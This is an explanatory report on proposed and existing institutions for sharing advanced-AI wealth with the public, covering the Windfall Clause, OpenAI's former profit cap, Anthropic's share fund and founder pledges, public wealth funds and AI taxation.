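# Institutions for sharing the benefits of advanced AI with the public

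## What these institutions would do and how to judge them

Institutions for sharing the benefits of advanced AI are organisations and legal arrangements that would give part of the wealth AI produces, or services bought with it, to people who own no share of an AI company. Advanced AI here means AI that can do much of the economically valuable work people now do. A few such institutions exist, such as the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns part of the company behind ChatGPT. Most are still proposals, including contracts that would require a company to give away very large profits and state funds that would hold AI shares and pay every citizen a dividend. Charities, governments and international bodies have long distributed wealth from other sources, such as oil and software, and their record is the best available evidence of how the proposed institutions might perform.

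### Why the gains may stay with shareholders

Most people live on wages, which spread income fairly widely because everyone has one brain and a limited number of working hours. There is no similar limit on how many shares a person can own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The poorer half of American households held 1.1% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%*. The next 40% held 11.6%, according to the companion Federal Reserve series, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth.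 Both series leave out shares inside workplace pension plans, so the middle has somewhat more than these figures show.

Inequality can rise from this starting point even if nobody buys or sells a single share. The model that Growiec and colleagues use splits national income into pay for human work, income from physical capital and income from AI, and it holds inequality within each stream constant. Once AI can perform every essential task, the portion that goes to human work shrinks, and total income takes on the more unequal pattern of capital. Suppose, for illustration, that the richest tenth receives 30% of all wages and 87% of all capital income. If wages make up 60% of national income, this tenth gets about 53% of the whole. If wages fall to 20%, it gets about 76%. (The wage figure is invented, and real capital income is less lopsided than shareholding, since it includes rent and small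 businesses. The direction of the change does not depend on either.)

In the same model's milder outcome, AI remains a tool that needs a person to use it, human work keeps a stable share of income, and the case for a special institution is much weaker. But stock prices are already moving wealth in the direction the pessimistic version predicts. The richest 1% held 31.7% of American wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), and three years of stock market gains were the main driver of the recent rise. Those gains can reverse, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) links the AI rally to a record 33% of household wealth in stocks at the end of 2025 and to larger losses if prices fall. A public institution that relied on AI shares for its funding would face the same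 risk.

### What there is to share, and what markets share already

The public can receive cash, ownership, public services such as schooling and health care, the use of AI itself, or the results of research that AI makes possible. Markets already spread some of these benefits. Where several companies compete, the price of using AI falls towards the cost of providing it, and the prices of goods that AI makes cheaper to produce fall too. Research results spread more unevenly, because a published proof is free immediately but a new drug may stay expensive until its patent runs out.

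How long AI will stay cheap is less certain. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are keeping prices low to grow quickly. Cullen O'Keefe, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, pointed out in a 2019 talk that an industry with only a few sellers can raise its prices and so shift the gain from customers to shareholders. Today's prices are therefore weak evidence of what AI will cost once the market settles. Low prices also do little for people who have lost their income.

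Cash and ownership are different, because dividends go only to people who already hold shares. Public services fall in between. AI may make a lesson or a diagnosis much cheaper, but a family without money gets it only if somebody else pays. An institution would therefore add most by giving people purchasing power or a stake in AI companies. One that offered free use of AI would have to show that it reached people whom cheap commercial services miss.

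### Five working parts

Any institution of this kind has a source of funds, a legal owner, a spending rule, a form of benefit and a system of control. Proposals tend to be detailed about one or two of these and vague about the others, so it helps to ask about each.

The money may come from a donation, a promised slice of profits, a tax, or a share levy (a tax that a company pays by issuing new shares to the state). The choice of asset matters as much as the amount. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do all essential tasks, income will shift towards whatever is scarcest alongside it, which in their model is hardware (computing power and robots). If they are right, a fund that held shares only in the developers of AI models could miss this income.

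The legal owner is whoever holds title to the money or shares. Ownership determines who can sell the shares, which creditors can claim the assets, and whether a later government can use them for something else.

The spending rule sets how much the institution pays out each year and how much stays invested. A fund that pays out 5% of its value a year and earns 5% after inflation can go on indefinitely. If it earns only 3%, it shrinks by about 2% a year in real terms.

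An institution must decide what form the benefit takes (cash, shares, services, access or research) and who receives it. An equal payment to everyone is simple to run but a poor way to help the people whom AI harms most. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names several such groups: residents who pay higher utility bills near data centres, creators whose work companies use to train models, and workers whom AI systems replace.

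Control covers who appoints the people in charge, who votes the shares and who can go to court when something goes wrong. It can be separate from ownership. A charity may own most of a company but have little say in it, or own a small stake and appoint the board.

One recent proposal specifies all five parts. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes a federal fund supplied by a one-time levy of 50% of the stock of the largest American AI companies. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The office says an initial 5% annual dividend would pay each American a little over $1,000.

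### The main legal forms

A foundation is a charity that holds assets and mainly makes grants to others. Its board usually chooses its own successors, and no shareholders or voters can remove board members. American tax law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year.

The trustees of a charitable trust legally own its property, but they have a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in the interest of others) to manage it for the purpose stated in the founding document. In the United States, a state's attorney general can sue trustees who neglect that purpose, but ordinary members of the public mostly cannot.

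A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. This legal form protects directors who want to be generous, but it gives the public no claim on the company's money. The company may still pay all its profits to shareholders, and under Delaware law, where many large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose.

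A state fund, or public wealth fund, is a pool of investments that a government owns on behalf of a whole population. Norway and Alaska built theirs from oil revenue. A statute usually sets the fund's rules, so a later legislature can change them.

An international fund collects money from several governments or donors and spends it across borders under a treaty or charter. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works this way, with both donor and recipient countries on its board. No single country's electorate controls such a fund, and any government can stop contributing to it.

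### From a principle to a bill

The philosopher Nick Bostrom ended his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with what he called the common good principle, which holds that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. The principle doesn't include a mechanism for achieving this goal. O'Keefe presented one in a 2019 talk, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) published the full version in *The Windfall Clause*. They proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any windfall profits, meaning yearly profits of roughly 1% or more of world economic output. They left largely open who would hand out the money, but they sketched three possible bodies, one of them called the Windfall Trust. An organisation with that name now exists. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS,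 introduces it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for the economic effects of AI.

By 2026 the idea had reached national politics. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that both Senator Sanders and President Trump were interested in public shareholdings. A few weeks later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% stake. The Washington proposals narrow the beneficiaries from humanity, as in Bostrom's principle, to Americans.

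### Five tests

O'Keefe and colleagues list four qualities to look for in any body that distributes AI wealth and warn that these can conflict.

Effectiveness is the amount of good done per dollar. This can be interpreted in two ways, which lead to different budgets. A fund that aims to do the most good of any kind might buy malaria treatment, while a fund that aims to repair the harms of AI would support people who have lost their jobs.

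Accountability means the people in charge answer for their decisions and cannot use the money for their own ends. The suggested tools are fairly ordinary: written reasons for large decisions, two-person approval of each transaction, duties that a court can enforce, and outside review.

Legitimacy means that the people an institution affects have some voice in it. O'Keefe and colleagues mention electing some decision-makers by popular vote, giving intergovernmental organisations a role, and giving individuals the right to challenge the management in court. All of these would be difficult for a fund with eight billion beneficiaries.

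A voluntary scheme needs firms to accept it, since it gets nothing from companies that refuse to sign. Acceptance also matters to compulsory schemes, because companies can sue. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warned that companies or their shareholders could challenge the Sanders levy as unconstitutional.

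A fifth test is durability, the capacity to keep working for decades through changes of government, management and fortune. O'Keefe and colleagues raise part of this problem as an objection to their own scheme: a company that owed money under the clause would by definition be among the most powerful actors in the world, and it might use that power to find loopholes or corrupt the officials who enforce the contract. For public funds, the concern is the opposite, a government short of cash.

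The clearest conflict is between accountability and acceptance by firms. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over how the money is spent so that they will sign, but they also want accountability to keep powerful actors from controlling the spending. A company might, for example, sign on condition that it fills two of seven seats on the fund's board. Some years later, the board might have to choose between hiring teachers and buying tutoring software, which the company sells. The fund would not exist if the company had been refused the seats, but its presence on the board leaves every such decision open to suspicion. The board could bar the two members from that vote, though a company that foresaw the rule might have asked for something else in return for signing.

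### Would ordinary taxes do?

The obvious alternative is to create no new institutions, since governments already tax profits and run schools, hospitals and pensions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that, at constant tax rates, a larger economy yields more revenue, which pays for better public services, which in turn raise productivity. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects to the assumption that a new technology needs a new kind of policy, and considers AI companies a poor fit for funds on the Norwegian or Alaskan model. Putting money from AI into the general budget also has a democratic advantage, because a legislature can weigh competing needs each year and direct the money to the people who have lost most.

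The assumption of constant tax rates is the weak point in this argument, because many states rely heavily on taxes on wages. If a state collects 30% of wages and 15% of capital income, and wages fall from 60% to 20% of national income, its revenue falls from 24% to 18% of national income. The economy must then grow by a third to restore the original revenue, and meanwhile more people need help. That growth may well happen, but the argument holds only if it happens quickly or the state raises taxes on capital.

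Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI can do all essential work, only policies that change who owns capital or who receives the income from it are likely to produce a lasting reduction in inequality. They favour either universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital, or a basic income funded by capital taxes. Only universal basic capital would need a new, dedicated institution, to hold the shares or hand them out. The basic income would need a tax office and a payment system, which rich countries already have.

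A better argument is that a promise or a fund that crosses borders could bring people money that their own treasury cannot. Taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, and few states are home to a leading AI company. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a country's residents lose profit that flows to foreign owners just as they lose profit that an AI system keeps for itself. A country without a leading AI company can tax sales or local data centres, but it cannot easily tax the profits.

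Timing also favours early commitments. Promising to give away a fortune costs a company little while the fortune is unlikely, but much more once the money is in sight, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues regard their project as urgent. They also claim that taxes tend to do less good per dollar than the best philanthropies. That comparison is not quite fair, because a new fund may not be among the best.

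The incentives that a dedicated institution creates count against it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have reason to make sure they never fail. The same would hold for a charity with most of its endowment in one company. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund as insurance against regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues openly offer companies something similar, listing a lower risk of heavy taxation or expropriation among the reasons to sign. If a donated dollar replaces a dollar of tax, the public is no richer, and a board rather than a legislature decides how to spend it.

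## Company and founder promises to give away AI wealth

### How the Windfall Clause works

A company can bind itself by contract to share its AI profits, without waiting for legislation. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one such contract, the Windfall Clause, between a signatory and a distributor. The signatory is a company that builds or uses AI systems capable of earning windfall profits, or is trying to. The distributor is a body that receives the money and spends it for the benefit of humanity. The company signs before it has any serious prospect of such profits, and from then on calculates each year what it owes.

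The company divides its worldwide profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profits, by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It uses an official estimate of gross world product, such as the World Bank's. The brackets work like those of an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of gross world product | Portion the company gives away |
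|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product would give nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 2%. It would give 0.209% of gross world product in total, or a little over 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues also work an example in dollars, in which a company earns $5 trillion in 2060 and the world economy is worth $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). It owes $488.12 billion in total for that year.

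The rates are only illustrative, but there are reasons for them. The 1% rate is roughly what a typical large American company gives to charity. It would raise little money, but it would give the distributor practice before the large sums arrived. A company that had paid small sums for years would also find it hard to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding. The 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate. Because the higher rates apply only to additional profit, a company always keeps more by earning more.

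### Who would owe money now

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues found that only one company, the Saudi state oil company Aramco, earned enough to reach the first bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product that year. By 2025 several technology companies also earned enough. World output was then roughly $117 trillion, so payments would have started at a profit of about $117 billion. According to the companies' annual accounts, Alphabet, which owns Google, earned nearly $160 billion before tax in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia earned about $140 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Apple earned about $133 billion and Microsoft about $124 billion in their 2025 financial years.

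Alphabet would have owed about $400 million, and the four technology companies together less than $1 billion. The 20% bracket began at $1.17 trillion, more than seven times Alphabet's profit. Much of the companies' profit came from phones, advertising and office software. The formula counts all profit to avoid arguments about how much came from AI.

None of the four is mainly a developer of AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how badly a profit trigger can fit such a company. Its shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). It had an estimated 16.9 billion shares before its stock market flotation (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), so it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. But its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11% (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic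 Files Its S-1*), which gives an operating profit of under $2 billion for the quarter. At this rate, Anthropic would have to become about sixteen times as profitable before it owed anything.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 include a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to a revaluation of notes after the company's stock rose. A formula based on reported profits would have counted this rise in Anthropic's value as a loss.

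The company's profit is low today, but investors value it at $1.5 trillion because they expect large profits later, and the clause would apply to those. Even the profits investors hope for may fall short of the thresholds, however. If a mature company is worth 25 times its yearly pre-tax profit, a plausible assumption, the first payments begin at a value of about $2.9 trillion and the 20% bracket at about $29 trillion. Meanwhile, early shareholders can sell at a price that already includes the hoped-for profits, and the public gets nothing from the sale.

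### Promising shares instead of profits

O'Keefe and colleagues consider several other formulas and call one based on market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, especially promising. Managers can understate profits, but they can't easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. The drawback is that a company might owe money in a year when it has earned none.

Paying in shares avoids this problem. Once the company's value passes an agreed threshold, it creates new shares and gives them to a nonprofit. If it has 1 billion shares and issues 50 million more, the existing owners hold about 95% of the company and the nonprofit holds the rest. The company pays no cash. A variant uses contingent convertible bonds, which the nonprofit holds from the start and can exchange for shares only if the windfall occurs. Their practical advantage is that someone outside the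 company already holds the claim when it becomes valuable.

Anthropic has set up something close to the share version. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The initial 846.8 million shares were worth about $75 billion at the closing price of 20 November, whereas Anthropic would have owed nothing under the illustrative Windfall Clause.

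The promise is weaker in other respects. The board can decline to add the extra shares, and the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so no independent body holds a claim. Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups. The timing fits O'Keefe and colleagues' expectation that companies would give partly to reduce political hostility. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) connected the announcement to a coming flotation and an increasingly negative public mood about AI.

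### May directors give so much away?

Company directors have a fiduciary duty to shareholders, so it was unclear whether the idea was legal. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, that people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had liked the idea for a while but had done little about it because of this uncertainty. O'Keefe took up the legal question as an intern there in 2018.

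O'Keefe and colleagues base their legal argument mostly on Delaware law, which allows companies to make charitable donations. Under the business judgment rule, courts there give directors considerable freedom to decide what is good for the company, and goodwill counts as a benefit. A donation must also be reasonable in size, and Delaware judges use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on the point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court let stand a gift to a museum that the two sides valued at anywhere from 7% to 17% of the company's net income.

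A windfall payment could exceed these proportions, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should look at the expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, soon after investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would be an absurd amount to pay someone for running a small start-up, but nobody in 2005 could have counted on the options being worth so much.

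They also estimate the clause's expected cost. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion a year forever, starting in 2060 (all figures are in 2010 dollars). Discounted at 10% a year, those payments have a present value of about $64.9 billion, and the 1% chance reduces that to $649 million. A board could defend a promise of that size, given that the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million.

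The result depends heavily on large profits being unlikely and many years away. If the company has a 50% chance of earning them, starting in five years, the same formula gives an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion. A company that signed early would still be bound, because the court would judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. A company that signs late has a weaker defence, but it could still succeed. Under the illustrative brackets, yearly payments stay below 10% of profits until profits reach about 1.9% of gross world product, so even a very rich signatory might remain near the guideline that Delaware judges use.

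A company's legal form also affects how easily its directors can justify a large gift. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, so its directors could justify one more easily than Nvidia's could. Chinese company law also includes a provision that firms should bear social responsibilities, but O'Keefe and colleagues call it aspirational and say their reading of Chinese law is preliminary.

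So the law is probably a smaller obstacle than persuading companies to sign. A board that expects large profits has less reason to sign, although O'Keefe and colleagues point out that signing earns goodwill years before the company has to pay. Fear of expropriation can also motivate a company to give money away, and they cite a precedent. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière, worried about criticism of its uranium profits in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had made. Valenti writes that among AI companies the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf", and proposes a small fee on data centre electricity that could start immediately.

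### Evasion, enforcement and competition

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would try hard to avoid paying. It might book its profits in a subsidiary or a sister company, so O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign and would count the profits of the whole group. The company might also try to pay the money to shareholders as dividends first, but it may only pay dividends from what is left after its liabilities, and a binding promise is a liability.

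A company that has signed might also sell its AI system to one that hasn't. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion to its owner, and two-thirds of that would go to the distributor under the clause, a much higher rate than in the brackets above. The shareholders would keep $1 trillion. Selling the system for $2 trillion would leave them with only about $667 billion, because the sale price counts as profit and two-thirds of it would also go to the distributor.

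These replies cover what a company owns, but not researchers who leave to start another company. Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and no promise by OpenAI would have bound Anthropic. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that other loopholes probably remain.

Enforcement falls first to the distributor, as the other party to the contract. It could sue for breach of the duty to perform a contract in good faith, or use fraudulent conveyance law, which helps creditors recover assets that a debtor has moved out of reach. It would need lawyers, money and a willingness to sue its only source of income. It would also need to be independent of the company, because the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. A company with influence over the distributor's board might get better terms without breaking any promise.

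The clause could also put companies that sign at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that large payments begin only when a company is already enormously successful, and that the top rate applies when little competition would be left. This is less convincing for the 20% bracket, since several rivals could each earn 2% of gross world product. For example, a new data centre might return 12% a year before tax. With a 25% corporate tax, a company outside the clause keeps 9%. A signatory first gives up a fifth of the return and then pays tax on the rest, so it keeps 7.2%. If investors require 8%, the signatory drops the project and its rival builds it. If every leading company signed, none would fall behind the others, but some worthwhile projects would still go unbuilt.

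### When companies would gain by joining

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) treats competition as a reason for AI companies to sign a promise to donate part of their winnings. It models companies racing towards a very valuable breakthrough. A company that neglects safety can move faster, but it raises the risk of a disaster that destroys the prize. If all the companies promise to donate part of the prize, winning is worth less to each of them, so they have less to gain by cutting corners.

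Pledging to donate part of the prize can benefit the rivals themselves if it slows the race enough. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, and their haste creates a 40% risk of disaster, so each can expect 30. If both pledge a fifth of the prize and the slower race lowers the risk to 20%, each can expect 32 (half of 80, times 0.8), even if it doesn't care about the causes that receive the donations. If the risk falls only to 35%, each can expect 26 and would do better without the pledge.

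In the paper's model, companies gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw once they learn how capable their rivals are. Joining is less attractive when "donation enmity" is higher, meaning that the donations go more to causes the company doesn't value.

The result depends on the assumption that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. Some AI executives talk as if this is true, but a company that expects to get rich safely gains little from a slower race. Companies must also believe that their rivals will pay. If they suspect that the winner will avoid paying, winning is worth as much as before and they have no reason to slow down.

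### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a related promise when it moved from a pure nonprofit to a "capped-profit" company in 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues list such a cap as a variant of their clause, and they liked that it directly addressed the case of a few very lucky shareholders.

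The promise lasted six years. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap, and a restructuring that October gave investors ordinary shares with no limit on returns. Sam Altman said the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but made less sense with many strong competitors. This explanation is only partly convincing, because if competition were going to hold profits down, the cap would never take effect and would cost investors nothing. Ordinary shares are simpler to issue and trade, but investors also had reason to want the cap gone because they thought it might one day apply to them.

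In exchange for giving up the cap on investors' returns, the nonprofit received a fixed stake of about a quarter of the company. The value of that trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the investors' caps had totaled $200 billion. If the company eventually paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap but would get $50 billion from its shares. If the company paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.8 trillion under the cap but would get $500 billion from its shares. The public therefore gains from the trade if OpenAI has ordinary success, but loses heavily if it earns the kind of windfall the cap was meant to share.

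OpenAI's nonprofit both benefited from the cap and controlled the company, so there was hardly anyone besides state attorneys general to defend the original terms. The attorneys general reached an agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, but it may change. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator, Fried, who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked for modifications should its structure make it harder to go public at a good price.

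Google made a smaller promise when it filed to go public in 2004, saying it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation. It followed through the next year, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. The amount was modest, and Google had little time to back out.

### The Anthropic founders and the Giving Pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their personal shares in the company to philanthropy. Together they held about 1.69 billion shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledged shares at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. At the 20 November closing price, the pledged shares would be worth about $120 billion if the founders had sold none, which is more than the company's own fund holds. But according to Sataua, Anthropic's filing describes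 the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the founders will give or to whom.

The founders would give up money but not much power by keeping the promise. A company made up of the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and they can give away their pledged shares without losing it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). By Sataua's account, a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how that share votes, though a separate trust chooses most of the board. Founders commonly hold on to stock to keep control, and this arrangement removes that reason.

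The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive American think tank, examined whether signers had kept that promise. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year, 32 are still billionaires, and the original signers' wealth has grown by 283%, according to The Wealth Advisor's account of the report. Only one living couple among them, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half. If the other living signers who are still billionaires fulfilled their pledges today, charities would receive another $370 billion, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports.

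Living signers haven't broken the pledge, since they can wait until they die to fulfil it, so the record of signers who have died is a better measure of whether people keep it. Of those 22, 8 had fulfilled the pledge, according to a summary of the study in the Longterm Wiki. A spokeswoman for the Giving Pledge told the Chronicle that it had created new norms of generosity and mobilised billions of dollars. Her claim is compatible with that record, but neither shows how much these people would have given without signing.

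Even completed gifts can take a long time to reach anyone. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the giving went to private foundations and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money, usually gets the tax deduction at once, and recommends grants later, with no general legal deadline. According to Lichtenberg's article on the founders' wealth, about 4.6 million of the shares listed for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are already in such funds. That is about 2% of his listed shares. A founder could meet the 80% target entirely through gifts to these funds before any working charity received a grant.

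The Founders Pledge, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a model, legally binds technology entrepreneurs to give a chosen percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares. The Anthropic and Giving Pledge promises, by contrast, are not legally binding and have no due date.

### Whether giving later is too late

A binding contract with a better trigger would still leave the ownership of AI unchanged until payments begin. Saffron Huang made this criticism in *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an August 2024 essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on democratic control of technology. Huang accepts that redistribution may turn out to be essential, but objects that the Windfall Clause lets wealth concentrate before sharing it. She argues for predistribution, which means giving people the opportunity to benefit from AI from the beginning.

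The P2P Foundation's *Solving AI-Driven Inequality Through the Predistribution of Wealth* reproduces a passage arguing that people with concentrated wealth can use it to influence governments, while people who feel economically secure may be more likely to vote and take part in public life. The essay also calls for communities around the world to have access to AI so that they can help decide how it develops. The education writer Stephen Downes, who discusses the essay, argues that AI's benefits belong to everyone because AI depends on publicly funded education and literacy.

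The criticism is right about timing. Under the illustrative brackets, a company could earn $1 trillion a year, and gain the influence that comes with it, while giving away less than 1% of that money. O'Keefe and colleagues did not present the clause as a complete solution, and they support public measures for the many situations in which no company earns a windfall.

One difficulty with predistribution is that it covers very different policies. The essay opens with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a state that invests fairly in the skills of all its citizens. Spreading skills helps if people go on earning wages. But if AI can do nearly all paid work, as in the harsher version of the model that Growiec and colleagues use, a better education no longer secures an income, and only a share of the capital does. Companies could hand over such shares voluntarily, as Anthropic has begun to do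 with its fund. If a company won't, a government has to buy the shares or require their transfer by law.

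## Taxes and public shareholdings in AI companies

A state can obtain part of AI's wealth by collecting cash taxes from companies or their customers, accepting donated shares, or requiring companies to hand over shares through a share levy. A tax raises money only once there are profits, sales or hardware to tax, whereas shares in a company such as Anthropic can be valuable years before it makes large profits. But the state can spend that value only if the company pays a dividend or someone buys the shares.

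### What a cash tax would fall on

Economists divide the income from capital into two parts. The normal return is the least that investors will accept for putting up their money. Anything above it is a rent, such as the extra profit of a company with few competitors. Suppose investors want at least 8% a year from a data centre. If they expect it to earn 8% and the state takes a quarter, they would get only 6%, so they don't build it. If they expect it to earn 30% and the state takes half of the 22 percentage points above the normal return, they would keep 19%, so they still build it.

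In a Brookings Institution working paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) use this distinction to judge taxes at two stages of AI development. In the first, AI displaces workers, but people still own the capital and consume what it produces. In the second, AI systems run companies largely by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, so little of it reaches anyone as income or goods.

Higher taxes on wages would not solve the problem at either stage. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a state can collect at most *s* / (1 + *εs*) of output by taxing wages, where *s* is the share of output that goes to workers and *ε* measures how much people cut back their work when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, an illustrative value, this maximum falls from 46% of output when workers receive 60% of it to 18% when they receive 20%.

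For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation towards consumption, because a steady consumption tax does not penalise saving. With a 25% sales tax, a person who has $100 can buy goods worth $80 today. If the person invests the money for a year at 10%, it becomes $110 and buys goods worth $88, which is still a 10% return. A 25% tax on investment income would cut that return to 7.5%. However, a consumption tax would need a high rate, and high rates encourage evasion. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the rate would be about 37.5% if the tax had to raise all the revenue that American governments now collect.

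The same reasoning separates the taxes that people have proposed for AI:

| Tax | What the state taxes | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | Company profit after depreciation and interest | Small, if the deductions exempt the normal return |
| Capital income tax | The normal return as well as rents | Less saving and investment |
| Compute or robot tax | Equipment that companies use in production | Fewer data centres and robots |
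| Usage tax on consumers | AI services at the final sale | Buyers switch to untaxed goods |
| Usage tax on businesses | AI that companies use to make other products | Companies use less AI, and the tax builds up along the supply chain |

A fee per token (a small unit of text that a model reads or writes) could be either kind of usage tax, depending on whether businesses pay it. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of an Anthropic advisory council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also opposes the tax, arguing that its supporters are too confident about how AI will affect work.

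One reason to accept the distortion caused by a robot tax is that it might steer companies toward developing tools that help workers, by making it less profitable to replace them. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument for the early part of the transition, but once human work has lost most of its value, no tax can make companies want more of it.

One difficulty with taxing rents is that they are hard to distinguish from the winnings of a successful gamble. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on AI, nine fail, and the tenth ends up with $120 billion. The winner appears to have earned a rent of $110 billion, but investors as a group put in $100 billion and made 20%. If the state took half of the winner's gain, investors would get back $65 billion of their $100 billion and might not invest next time.

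In the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood reverse their advice and favour a direct tax on AI capital. They compare the AI entity's capital to a growing tree, which will be smaller later if the public harvests more now. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax rate depends only on how patient people are. If people value consumption next year 4% less than consumption today, the best rate is 4% of what the AI entity holds after its own spending. In a variant where fast growth makes people want to consume more now, the rate is about 11%.

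### How much revenue AI profits could bring

American taxes currently fall lightly on capital income, the kind that AI may create. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine a scenario in which AI raises productivity growth by one percentage point a year and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. They assume an effective tax rate of 15% on this income, because companies can deduct the cost of new equipment and investors can put off tax on their gains. After thirty years, federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP. The reduction would be about twice as large, 94% of GDP, if the same people received the extra income partly as wages and paid their usual average rate of 25.9%.

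Congress could close some of this gap by raising existing taxes on profits and capital gains. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital reduce investment and growth, and that capital can move abroad unless other countries raise their taxes too. A tax on AI companies alone would also require the government to define an AI company, or to estimate how much of each company's profit comes from AI.

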